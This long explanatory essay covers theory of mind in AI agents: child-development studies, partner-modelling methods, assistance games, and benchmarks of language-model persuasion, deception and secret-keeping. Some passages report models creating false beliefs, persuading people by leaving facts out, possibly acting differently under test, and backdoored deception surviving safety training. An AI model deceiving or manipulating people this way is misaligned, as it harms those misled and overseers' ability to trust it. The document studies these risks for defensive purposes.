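People should attempt the same versions, because Strachan and colleagues' results suggest that testers overestimate how easily people cope with altered stories. A should also work with several kinds of partner, including people and a copy of itself. The copy is included because one of Mu and colleagues' adaptive agents failed when paired with a copy of itself.

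Demanding tasks built from earlier failures are good for finding weaknesses, and Hu and colleagues think they are appropriate when a mistake could hurt someone. But to estimate how often A will let B down in normal work, the tester needs a random sample of situations from real projects, including the many in which B already knows about the file.

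## Shared goals, helping and informing

If agent A predicts that agent B will open the wrong folder, A can warn B, carry on with its own work, or exploit the mistake. A's choice depends on whether B's success is one of A's goals, and a theory of mind doesn't determine that.

Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005), in *Understanding and sharing intentions*, argue that people differ most from other apes in taking part in activities with a shared goal. Other apes understand that others have goals but, on this view, don't take part in such activities. They call the skills and motivation that these activities require "shared intentionality". *We can work it out* quotes a philosophical definition, on which each partner intends that the group do the job through individual plans that fit together, and everyone knows this about everyone else. Two coding agents that are both trying to make the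 tests pass have the same goal, but they share it in this sense only if each also plans around the other's part.

### Toddlers who help

Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, gave 24 infants aged 18 months ten chances to help a man they had just met. In one task, he dropped a marker and reached for it in vain. In another, he bumped into a closed cabinet with his arms full of magazines. In a third, a spoon fell through a hole in a box, and he tried to get it out through the hole because he didn't know about a flap on the side. Each task had a control version in which he had no problem, such as one where he threw the marker on the floor on purpose.

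Each infant saw five of the ten tasks with a problem and the other five without one. In six tasks, infants performed the helpful action significantly more often when the man had a problem. This rules out tidiness alone as the explanation, because infants who only wanted to tidy up would have picked up the marker in both versions. All but two infants helped at least once.

The children also helped quickly, after 5.2 seconds on average. The man looked only at the object for the first ten seconds, and 84% of the help came in that time, before he had looked at the child or said anything. He never rewarded the children, and according to *The roots of human altruism* (2008), rewards make infants less inclined to help.

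Three young chimpanzees raised by people took similar tests with a familiar caretaker. All three fetched objects she was reaching for, and did so much less often when she wasn't reaching, but they didn't reliably help with the other kinds of problem. They may have been less willing to help with those, or they may not have seen what was wrong, since an outstretched arm makes a goal unusually obvious. *Spontaneous altruism by chimpanzees* (Warneken, Hare and colleagues, 2007) found that semi-free-ranging chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar person as much as infants did, so unwillingness seems the less likely explanation.

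### Warning someone before a mistake

Agent B won't visibly need help, as the man with the marker did, until it has opened the wrong folder, so agent A has to predict the mistake and act earlier. Infants seem to do something similar. *Analysis of the cognitive processes* describes an experiment in which 12-month-olds pointed out a fallen object to an adult more often when the adult hadn't seen it fall.

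*18-Month-Olds Predict Specific Action Mistakes Through Attribution of False Belief, Not Ignorance* (Knudsen and Liszkowski, 2012) tested whether infants warn someone about the specific mistake that person is about to make. An experimenter showed the infant that she liked a toy and was disgusted by some crumpled material. She put the toy in one of two boxes and left. A second experimenter then pocketed the toy and put some of this material in both boxes. When the first experimenter came back to play, the infant could point to either box, to both or to neither.

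The second experiment repeated the first but had the woman treat the two boxes more alike. In the third, she took the toy out again and handed it to the other experimenter before leaving, so she couldn't know where it would be. Each experiment had 19 infants, and the table shows how often they pointed per trial.

| What the woman believes | Box where she had put the toy | Other box |
|---|---|---|
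| The toy is where she left it (first experiment) | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| The toy is where she left it (second experiment) | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| She doesn't know where the toy is (third experiment) | 0.44 | 0.46 |

The design is neat because the toy was gone from both boxes, so merely assuming that the woman would get it wrong gave infants no reason to prefer one box. But the effects are small, the tests were one-sided, and the preference was not significant on the first trial alone. Knudsen and Liszkowski also analysed the experiments with the mistaken and the ignorant woman separately, without testing whether the results differed. The infants may have kept only a simple record of where the woman last left the toy. The result needs a large replication.

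The study is better evidence that infants volunteer warnings, because nobody had trained them to point or asked them to. A would do the equivalent by telling B about the one file B is about to look for, rather than sending a list of everything that has changed.

### Does cooperation teach children about beliefs?

So far, helping has looked like a use for theory of mind. Michael Tomasello thinks theory of mind also depends on cooperation, because children come to understand beliefs by sharing attention and goals with other people.

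*Joint attention to mental content and the social origin of reasoning* (O'Madagain and Tomasello, 2019) describes how this could happen. Infants start to engage in joint attention at around nine months. For example, a child and a parent both attend to an apple, and each can tell that the other is too. If the parent grimaces, the child can see that the grimace is about the apple, and so learns that someone else can dislike a thing she likes.

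Between the ages of four and five, children become able to do the same with ideas. If one person says "I think we should go for a picnic" and another replies "that's a terrible idea, it's raining", the word "that" refers to the plan. Nobody can see the plan, but the words let both people attend to it and judge it differently. From such conversations, a child can discover that one person may accept a claim that another rejects. She needs to know this to understand that Sally takes "the marble is in the basket" to be true.

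*How children come to understand false beliefs* (Tomasello, 2018) uses the account to explain why infants pass some false-belief tests that three-year-olds fail. On his view, infants only track what a person has experienced. At around three, children discover that things are a certain way whatever anyone thinks, and they overuse this discovery by expecting Sally to look for the marble where it really is. A year or so later, they learn to coordinate her view with the objective one.

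Moll, Nichols and Mackey (2020), in *Rethinking Human Development and the Shared Intentionality Hypothesis*, accept much of Tomasello's general theory but deny that three-year-olds lose an ability they had as infants. The dip appears only when researchers compare infants' looks with older children's answers. Two-year-olds do as badly as three-year-olds on direct questions, and worse than them when researchers measure looks or actions. Moll and colleagues also argue that Tomasello says too little about what changes at four, and that some of his explanations for the failures conflict. If children assume that Sally has somehow found out where the marble is, they have no reason to tell her by naming the box.

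Their objection to the dip seems right, and ManyBabies 2 did not find belief tracking in toddlers, which makes the supposed early success doubtful too. Sauciuc and Persson (2023), in *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, dispute another claim, that only humans have these skills. They cite chimpanzees and bonobos that are more likely to give alarm calls when their companions don't know about a threat, and apes that adjusted their help to what a person believed. The form of joint attention also varies across cultures, and in some cultures children pass the standard false-belief tasks up to four years later than Western children.

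Builders don't have to settle the argument about apes to train agents, but it matters whether cooperation and disagreement are good ways to learn. The evidence from deaf children and from the 2003 training studies suggests that children learn well from conversation. *The SocialAI school* already applies Tomasello's sequence to artificial agents, from following gaze to joint attention to resolving disagreements. Nobody has shown that agents trained this way cooperate better than agents trained in other ways.

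### Working out who is doing what

Partners who share a goal still have to divide the work. In 2021, Sarah Wu, Rose Wang and colleagues described a method called Bayesian delegation and tested it in a cooking game in which agents share a small kitchen and can't talk. A recipe consists of subtasks, such as chopping a tomato or fetching a plate. At every move, each agent goes through four steps:

1. It lists the possible allocations of agents to subtasks. Two agents may work on one subtask together, for example by passing a tomato across a counter.
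2. It gives each allocation a starting probability, which is higher if the work would take less time.
3. It multiplies this by the probability of everyone's actions so far under that allocation, as in inverse planning.
4. It picks the most probable allocation and does its own part.

Suppose a software release needs a bug fix and a page of release notes. Agent B opens the file that contains the bug. The probability that it would do this is 0.8 if it is working on the fix and 0.1 if it is writing the notes.

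| Allocation | Before B acts | After B opens the file |
|---|---|---|
| A fixes the bug, B writes the notes | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| A writes the notes, B fixes the bug | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| A and B fix the bug together | 0.20 | 0.31 |

When B sees A start on the notes, it becomes more confident that the bug is its own job. Because both agents choose from the same list of ways to divide the work, neither has to guess how many levels deep the other is reasoning. They can still clash if they start at the same moment with equal probabilities, and they can then resolve the clash only after one of them happens to act differently.

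Agents that used Bayesian delegation worked together better than those that used simpler methods, and they also worked well with unfamiliar kinds of partner. Their inferences resembled those of people watching the game. But every agent could see the whole kitchen. To use the method on a real project, A would also have to consider that B may be fixing a bug that somebody else has already fixed.

"Imagined We" models, which Ning Tang, Tao Gao and colleagues developed at about the same time, start from the group instead. Each agent imagines that a single mind, "we", directs everybody. The agent infers from everybody's actions what this mind intends, and does its own share. In their simulated hunts, hunters have to settle on one of several equally good targets without speaking.

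An agent in such a model also treats its own actions as evidence, since its partners can see them. Say there are two targets, left and right, and a hunter steps towards the group's target 80% of the time. If A steps left, the probability that "we" are after the left target rises from 0.50 to 0.80. If B then steps left as well, it rises to 0.94, but if B steps right, it drops back to 0.50. Both hunters reach the same figures if both saw both steps. If B missed A's step, their estimates of what "we" want will differ, and a message would be the quickest way to fix that.

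### When to ask

Both methods assume that the agents know which goals are worth pursuing, but an assistant often doesn't know what its user wants. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalized this problem as a game, now usually called an assistance game. A person and a machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The machine starts with probabilities for the possible rewards and updates them from what she does and says. It therefore gains by learning about her goal, and she gains by teaching the machine, even if this means acting less efficiently than she would alone.

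Suppose an assistant is tidying a folder and finds some old drafts. It estimates a 0.8 chance that the user wants them deleted. Deleting unwanted drafts is worth 10 points to her, deleting drafts she needs is worth −50, and answering a question is worth −1.

| The assistant's choice | She wants them deleted (0.8) | She wants to keep them (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 10 | −50 | −2 |
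| Leave them alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then do as she says | 9 | −1 | 7 |

The assistant should ask if the probability that she wants the drafts deleted is between 10% and 98%. Below that range it should leave the drafts alone, and above it the question isn't worth her time. The table assumes she answers correctly. If she sometimes misreads the question, asking at a probability of 80% is still better than leaving the drafts alone, as long as she answers correctly more than about 61% of the time.

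Deferring works similarly. The assistant could say it is about to delete the drafts and let her stop it. In a 2017 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a machine that is unsure of a person's goal can have a reason to let her switch it off, because her decision is evidence about that goal.

The weakness is that the machine has less reason to ask or defer as it becomes more certain, even when it is wrong. An assistant that is wrongly 99% sure that it should delete the drafts will do so without asking. Ryan Carey pointed out in 2018 that a machine with a faulty model of the person's rewards may also ignore her attempts to stop it. For actions the assistant can't undo, a fixed rule to ask first is safer than relying on its own estimate.

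### Partner models in teams of language models

Language models can already predict in writing what a partner will do, so the simplest way to give an agent a partner model is to ask it for that prediction. Kostka and Chudziak (2026) tried this in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, with three agents that supplied a small city with food, medicine and security. A district's health fell whenever its stocks ran low. In some runs, each agent first wrote down what it expected the others to do. In others, it wrote down its own beliefs about the city, and a logic program checked them for contradictions. The remaining runs used both steps or neither.

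Results differed across the five language models, all from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o kept the districts healthy in every version. GPT-3.5-Turbo improved with both additions. Llama 3.1 8B did best when it only wrote about the others, and got worse when it also had to state its own beliefs. The weaker models often predicted their partners wrongly, which led to poor coordination. Kostka and Chudziak did not test whether any of the differences were statistically significant, so the study mainly shows that adding a partner model doesn't reliably improve performance.

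Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *TOM2VEC*, suspect that part of the problem is writing the prediction in words, because a sentence tends to commit the agent to one guess. Their method, ToM2Vec, trains an agent to represent its partner's thoughts as ten vectors, which are lists of numbers inside the network. Training works like this:

1. The partner, a copy of the same language model, writes out its reasoning about its next move.
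2. The researchers take ten vectors from the partner's internal activity, at the start, the end and eight points in between.
3. The agent sees only its own side of the game and produces ten vectors of its own.
4. Training adjusts the agent so that its vectors point in the same directions as the partner's.

After training, the agent no longer needs access to the partner's reasoning. It first produces its ten vectors, then reasons and acts with them in its context. The experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and compared ToM2Vec with several alternatives. The table gives average scores in a cooking game, the share of negotiations that ended in a deal, and scores in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards.

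| Agent | Cooking | Deals | Hanabi (out of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 94.7 | 62% | 8.9 |
| Prompted to think about its partner | 96.4 | 68% | 9.6 |
| Trained to describe its partner's reasoning in words | 97.6 | 64% | 10.6 |
| ToM2Vec | 106.7 | 71% | 11.3 |
| Told its partner's actual intention and next action | 117.7 | not tested | not tested |

In the cooking game, ToM2Vec gave about half the improvement that came from telling the agent its partner's intentions. Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent, which estimates how deeply its partner reasons, scored only 98.9. The gains carried over to other partners. With GPT-5.4, a much stronger model not used in training, the ToM2Vec agent's team scored 17 points more on average than the untrained agent's team.

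The other results are less secure. Sivakumaran and colleagues describe the rise in deals as significant, but their *p*-values are 0.078 against the untrained agent and 0.607 against the prompted one. In Hanabi, ToM2Vec significantly outperformed the untrained agent but not the one trained to use words.

It is also hard to tell how much of the gain comes from modelling the partner. None of the alternatives learned ten vectors about something else, such as its own next thoughts, so the extra internal steps may have helped by themselves. The agents' answers to a set of questions offer some evidence that the extra steps were not the only cause. When asked what its partner believed it was trying to do, the ToM2Vec agent was right 52% of the time, compared with 42% for the untrained agent and 17% for guessing. Even a good model of a partner does not help if the agent shares information with the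 partner too late, as agents often did in EnactToM.

ToM2Vec also makes the agent harder to supervise. If A writes "B thinks the settings file is in the old folder", a person can read the sentence and correct it, but she can't do that with ten lists of numbers.

### What people expect of a machine

People who work with an agent also need to predict it, and they start from what they know about other people. *Theory of AI Mind* (Dietz, Outa and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a variant of the false-belief task. In a video, a man called Scotty tells a smart speaker in his office, called Paisia, that his favourite song is "The Wheels on the Bus". He then tells a second speaker in the dining room, also called Paisia, that it is actually "The Itsy Bitsy Spider". Back in the office, he asks the first speaker to play his favourite song. In another version, two women, both called Paisia, replace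 the speakers.

The 57 adults mostly expected the first woman to play the first song and the first speaker to play the second song. They understood that two speakers in one house may use the same stored information. The 131 children were aged three to eight, and from about five they expected the speaker, like the woman, to know only what Scotty had told it. Seven- and eight-year-olds with several connected speakers at home may have been starting to answer like adults, but the difference was not statistically significant.

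The children wrongly assumed that information given to one of these speakers would not reach another, but that assumption would be correct for many current agents. Two copies of a language model have the same training, but unless their developer connects them, neither has access to what a user has told the other. An adult who has learned that devices share information could easily expect these agents to do so too. Since neither assumption is safe, the agent has to tell people whether it shares what they tell it with other agents.

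To predict an agent from its beliefs and goals, a person needs to know at least four things:

- **What it has seen.** A should show which files it has read and when, so that a colleague can tell if its information is out of date.
- **What it remembers and shares.** She needs to know if A will still have her instructions tomorrow, and if B has them too.
- **What it is trying to achieve.** A short statement of the goal lets her correct a misunderstanding before A acts on it.
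- **When it will act without asking.** Otherwise, she can't tell if silence from A means that it has done nothing.

The first two should come from A's logs, not from its account of what it knows. A builder can then check if the disclosure works by running the Sally-Anne test with A in Sally's place. The builder moves a file while A is busy and asks the user which folder A will open.

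## Deceiving, persuading and keeping secrets

*A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* (Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd, 2026) defines lying as saying something one believes to be false so that someone else will believe it. This definition covers both a scammer and a guest who praises a dinner they disliked. Both must recognise that the listener's beliefs can differ from the facts and guess how a remark will change those beliefs. An AI agent that knows where its partner wrongly expects to find a file has the same kind of knowledge, and could use it to correct the partner's mistake or to deceive the partner.

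### Lying for oneself

Children start to lie at about two and a half. In *Lying and Theory of Mind*, Lee and Imuta (2021) combined 81 studies of 7,826 children aged 2 to 14 and found a correlation of 0.23 between theory of mind and lying, which means theory of mind accounts for only about 5% of the differences in children's lying. The link might exist because lying gives children practice in thinking about beliefs.

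In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, Ding and colleagues (2015) tested whether learning about mental states leads children to deceive. They worked with three-year-olds who had been unable to lie in a hiding game. In games of this kind, the child hides a sticker under one of two cups, the experimenter asks where it is, and the child keeps it if the experimenter looks in the wrong place. The researchers randomly assigned the children to lessons about mental states or physical concepts. Those who learned about mental states began to deceive consistently, and the effect lasted for more than a month.

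Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood* that the control group also lied more and more over the six days of testing after the training, though always less than the trained group. The lessons seem to have sped up something children can also pick up by playing.

In *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021) followed 97 Chinese children through three rounds of tests without giving them lessons. Each round included ten turns at the hiding game.

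| Average age | Lies in ten turns | Passed diverse desires | Passed knowledge access | Passed false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 months | 4.6 | 91% | 33% | 10% |
| 51 months | 6.2 | 97% | 60% | 30% |
| 54 months | 8.4 | 99% | 89% | 51% |

Children's understanding that people want different things predicted how their lying developed between the first test and the second. False-belief understanding did not predict how lying would develop from one test to the next. Knowledge access (understanding that someone else may not know what the child knows) and self-control narrowly missed statistical significance as predictors between the second test and the third.

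The first row of the table may explain why false belief mattered so little. The children lied on nearly half of their turns at an age when only one in ten passed the false-belief task. The experimenter always looked under the cup the child pointed to, so a child could win every time by learning to point to the empty one, without considering what the experimenter believed. Lessons about minds may help a child discover this trick, but they aren't necessary. The finding about desires is fragile because only about nine children failed the desires task at the first test.

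### Lying for others

*Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children* by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the same game, but the 109 children played on behalf of an absent child, who would get the prizes. Three-year-olds lied on an average of 1.7 of the ten turns, and five-year-olds on 6.7. After the researchers controlled for age, children who understood false beliefs lied more (a correlation of 0.27), and so did children who were better at saying how characters in stories felt (0.29).

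In their own experiment, Gao and colleagues gave nine- and ten-year-olds a disappointing present and tested whether they would pretend to like it. Of 115 children, 35 did so straight away. The study continued with 66 who had told the truth. About half of these had four weekly lessons on stories about misunderstandings, persuasion, double bluffs and jokes, and the rest read stories about physical events. Two weeks after the lessons, the first group was more likely to tell the polite lie, but six months later the effect had faded. Each group was taught together by a single teacher, so a difference between the teachers may have contributed to the effect.

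According to Gao and colleagues, Lee and Imuta's meta-analysis found that theory of mind was linked about as strongly to kind lies as to selfish ones. Better theory of mind can also go with more honest behaviour. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* cites a study in which preschoolers with higher theory of mind scores were less likely to cheat in a guessing game.

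Children's motives and their sense of what is allowed also affect whether they deceive. In *The influence of mutually beneficial and self-beneficial situations on the lying behavior*, four- and five-year-olds judged an untrue statement more kindly if both sides gained from it, and were more likely to say they would make it themselves.

### Persuading with true statements

Someone who wants a friend to become vegan can talk about animals, the climate or recipes, and will do better if she knows which the friend cares about. Psychologists usually test this skill in children by asking them which of a few arguments suits a particular listener. *I can talk you into it* (Slaughter, Peterson and Moore, 2013) found a link between theory of mind and persuasion in young children, but a 2007 study by Karen Bartsch and colleagues found no systematic one. In *Nimble negotiators* (2018), 167 children aged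 3 to 12 tried to persuade someone in unscripted conversations. Older children used informative arguments more often, whether they were typically developing, deaf or autistic.

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, devised a harder game for adults and language models. They use "planning theory of mind" to mean the ability to plan how to change someone's mental states, rather than only predict what follows from them. In the game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three proposals. The persuader knows nine facts about the proposals, four of which the target doesn't know. The persuader can't say anything false but can leave things out.

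As a smaller example of the game, suppose agent A wants agent B to choose software library X. B gives a library one point if it is fast and one if it is secure, and subtracts one if it is insecure. At first, B knows only that library Z is fast.

| Library | B's score at first | After A says that X is fast and Z is insecure | After A adds that Y is fast and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 1 |
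| Y | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A gets what it wants only if it mentions two of the four facts and keeps quiet about the other two. Everything A says is true, but B ends up with a library it would have rejected if it had known what A knew.

In some games the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in others it had to ask. The target was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and always chose the best proposal on the facts it had. Revealing facts at random worked at most 7.5% of the time. The 124 human participants won 22% of games when they could see the target's knowledge and values, and 29% when they had to ask. The language model o1-preview won 78% when it could see them, but did no better than chance when it had to ask.

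In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a newer model, o3, and then replaced the program with people. Some of these people played a role with assigned values, and others decided by their own values. The table shows how often each persuader succeeded.

| Target | o3, must ask | People, must ask | o3, can see | People, can see |
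|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| Person playing a role | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| Person with her own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

With human targets, o3 was significantly better than human persuaders only when it could see the target's knowledge and values. It had failed with the program but persuaded about half of the people, even though it averaged only 0.4 questions per game in the role-playing games where it had to ask. It gave people a lot of information, and they often volunteered what they wanted. People may also have gone along with the persuader when two proposals looked equally good, whereas the program kept to its first choice. Given the same facts, the program would have agreed with o3 in only 2% of these games.

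So a model can be persuasive without finding out much about the person it is talking to. Moore and colleagues also suggest, on weaker evidence, that people understand mental states as causes of behaviour, while o3 relies on associations. They acknowledge that o3 may instead have been bad at planning several steps ahead or at talking to such an uncooperative target. If people do understand minds causally, it is also odd that they gained nothing from being shown what the program wanted. The 94% comes from only 18 games, because the researchers excluded about two-thirds of the games in that experiment.

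o3 dates from April 2025, so its failure to ask the right questions is weak evidence about current models. Its success at persuading people is more likely to carry over, because there is no obvious reason for newer models to be less persuasive.

### Changing a belief by acting

An agent can also change what someone believes without saying anything. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reverses the Sally-Anne task, so the model has to create the false belief itself. One goal might be that Olivia is in the cafeteria and believes the laptop is in the break room, when it is actually in reception. The model moves objects and sends characters from room to room until everyone believes what the goal requires.

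The researchers used 120 sets of goals in five settings, including a hospital and a wedding, which made 600 tasks. In 440 of them, at least one goal involved a false belief. Each task also had a question version, in which the model read a story with the same outcome and had to say who believed what. These are the results for the 440 tasks:

| | Brought about the beliefs | Answered every question correctly |
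|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% |
| People | 55% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 84% |

Two older Claude Haiku models almost never succeeded. Ranking the four models in the table by their answers to the questions alone would have reversed their order, although Opus and Sonnet differed by just one task. GPT-5 also succeeded in 74 tasks whose questions it got wrong, so a safety test consisting only of questions could miss an ability to deceive.

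The tasks had an important simplification, which was that the characters went wherever the model sent them. The comparison with people is also rough, because the 40 participants used a drag-and-drop display instead of text after people did unexpectedly badly with text in a pilot.

Models and people both had more difficulty creating false beliefs than true ones. This offers little reassurance about alignment, although Slater and colleagues call it a positive signal. Creating a false belief takes more planning because the agent has to keep somebody from seeing something, and better planners will have less trouble with that. The difference was already much smaller for GPT-5. Slater and colleagues also told the models which beliefs to produce, so the study measures whether models can deceive, not whether they would choose to.

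### Telling the right agent

Keeping a secret at work is harder than saying nothing, because colleagues need some of what you know. *SOTOPIA-TOM* by YS, Wang and colleagues (2026) tests this with 160 scenarios from eight sectors, including healthcare and finance. In one, a manager, a human resources agent and a finance agent are planning layoffs. The human resources agent has to explain the rules to the others without revealing that a particular employee is on protected leave.

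Each scenario has three to five agents. They can write to everyone or send private messages, and each has some facts that it may share openly, some that it may share only in private, and some that it must not share. A judge model, GPT-5.2, scores four things:

- whether agents pass on what they should, to the right recipient and in the right channel
- whether they ask the right colleague for what they need
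- how quickly they get it
- how often they leak something serious

The overall score, from 0 to 1, is the geometric mean of the four, so an agent can't do well by staying silent or by telling everyone everything. Two of the researchers checked the judge's decisions on 30 conversations and found that 94.7% of the decisions were correct.

YS and colleagues compared a plain prompt with several others. One made the agent go through a privacy checklist before each message. Another made it check for leaks and keep a running record of what every other agent knew, wanted and thought of it.

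| Model | Leaks, plain prompt | Leaks, checklist | Leaks, record of others | Overall, plain prompt | Overall, record of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2% | 8.8% | 2.7% | 0.153 | 0.402 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 24.3% | 17.7% | 8.6% | 0.379 | 0.560 |
| GPT-5 | 8.1% | 3.8% | 7.6% | 0.526 | 0.605 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.5% | 5.1% | 1.5% | 0.239 | 0.302 |

The record raised the overall score of all six models. To test whether any extra notes would have done the same, the researchers gave GPT-4o a record of the same form about its own plans. Its leaks fell only to 7.1%, and its overall score rose only to 0.329. Thinking about the others therefore helped GPT-4o protect secrets as well as share information. For GPT-5, however, the checklist prevented more leaks than the record did, so a better model of other minds may not be enough for a builder who cares most about privacy.

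GPT-5 had the best overall score, 0.621, when prompted to analyse the other agents afresh at every turn. Every model was weakest at asking, where the top score was 0.32. In 80% of the failures to ask properly, the agent never asked. Leaks alone are a poor measure of performance. With the plain prompt, DeepSeek-R1 leaked less than the other models in the table but had a low overall score, partly because it sometimes addressed messages to the wrong names.

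### The same inference, used for and against someone

Winnie Street, one of Slater's co-authors, examines this double use in a 2024 paper on the opportunities and risks of theory of mind in language models. She considers how a model talking with a single user works out that person's goals, adapts its conversation, and shows empathy or comes to seem human. She also considers how models might help groups of people agree on what AI should do, cooperate or compete, and make moral judgements.

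An agent can use its understanding of people to help or exploit them. An assistant that can work out what a vague request means saves its user time, but it could also work out which argument she is least able to resist. If it notices that she is lonely, it can encourage her to call a friend, or it can try to keep her talking to it. In a negotiation, an agent that understands both sides can look for a deal that suits them both, or help one side exploit the other's worries.

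Theory of mind also helps agents avoid being deceived. In *Triadic Werewolf*, Mittal (2026) had language models play a party game in which villagers try to vote out hidden werewolves. Mittal added a Jester, who wins only by being voted out and so tries to look guilty. When GPT-4.1 played every part, the villagers won all 11 games without a Jester but only 35% of games with one. Even the werewolves usually voted for the Jester on the first day, which lost them the game. The models reacted to suspicious behaviour without considering who might want to look suspicious. All three models in the study are well behind current models, but the weakness would matter in any agent that reads messages from strangers.

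Leaving theory of mind out of an agent would not make it safe. The agent would be less able to deceive, but also more tactless, more likely to leak a secret and easier to fool.

### Training for honesty

Agent A needs the same prediction to help B as to sabotage it, so a builder can't make the ability safe by removing a harmful part. The agents in *SOTOPIA-TOM* used their models of others to keep secrets because they were instructed to, whereas the models in Ackerman's game, where a lie could win points, lied to opponents more often when they reasoned. An agent can in principle have the ability without the disposition to exploit people, but its builder has to train and test its disposition separately from the ability.

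In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, which makes honesty an aim in its own right. But it is hard to decide what honesty requires. A rule against stating falsehoods would not have stopped A from steering B to library X. Requiring A to tell B everything relevant would have stopped it, but the same requirement would force the human resources agent to reveal who is on leave.

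A more workable rule would let an agent withhold a fact for a legitimate reason, preferably while saying that it is withholding something. It would forbid withholding a fact to get someone to make a choice she would reverse if she knew it. Some cases would still be hard to judge. Slater and colleagues describe a company's agent that chooses which documents to release so that journalists keep believing no new product is coming. They list this among the uses of the ability, though they also warn about manipulation, and many people would call it deception.

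Honesty is also difficult to measure, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. If people reward answers that seem honest, they partly reward the agent for being convincing, which is easier for an agent that can predict its judges well. Training in simulated projects avoids some of this problem, because the trainer knows what A has seen and can check whether A's messages made B's beliefs more accurate.

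Honesty training may also fail to remove existing deception. Mittal cites a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in which researchers deliberately built deceptive behaviour into models, and standard safety training did not remove it.

### Limiting what the agent infers

Another safeguard is to restrict what the agent knows about people. When o3 tried to persuade people with values of their own, it succeeded 43% of the time if it had to find out what they knew and valued, and 94% if it could see that information. The difference is no longer statistically significant under less strict rules for excluding games, so it is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a stored profile of someone's values makes a persuasive system more persuasive.

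A builder could let the agent infer only what a task needs. To help with a settings file, A has to know which version its user has seen, but not whether she is anxious about her job. The agent should also let her see and correct its guesses during the task, and delete them afterward. This applies especially to a running record like the one in *SOTOPIA-TOM*, which protects other people's secrets but is made up of guesses about what they want and think.

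Such limits give only partial protection, because people reveal a good deal in ordinary conversation, as o3's human targets did. An agent that isn't allowed to store a guess about a user's mood may still act on that guess within the same reply. The rule is easiest to enforce for records that a program keeps outside the model, where an auditor can read them.

### Testing what the agent does with what it knows

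A test of disposition has to give the agent a reason to misuse what it knows. MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark that Mittal also cites, does this with 134 text adventures in which an agent can often score higher by behaving unethically. A tester could reuse the settings file and change only how B's mistake affects A's score. A loses points in one version, gains points in another, and is unaffected in a third. In every version the tester also asks A where B thinks the file is, to confirm that A knows.

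Suppose A answers that question correctly every time, but warns B 90% of the time when B's mistake would hurt A and only 30% of the time when it would benefit A. A's model of B is accurate, and the 60-point drop measures A's willingness to exploit B.

To test persuasion, the tester can later tell the person the agent persuaded everything and ask whether she would still make the same choice. A high rate of reversals would show that the agent had been persuading people by leaving things out, even if it had never said anything false. A good adviser would see few reversals, because people who learn more after taking good advice rarely want to change their minds.

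Slater and colleagues note that models may recognise a test and behave differently during it, although they saw no sign of this in their own study. A tester can reduce the risk by hiding test cases among ordinary tasks and by checking logs of the agent's real work for the same pattern. Nobody will have asked A in those logs what B believed, but the tester can often work out B's beliefs from the files B had opened and the messages it had received.
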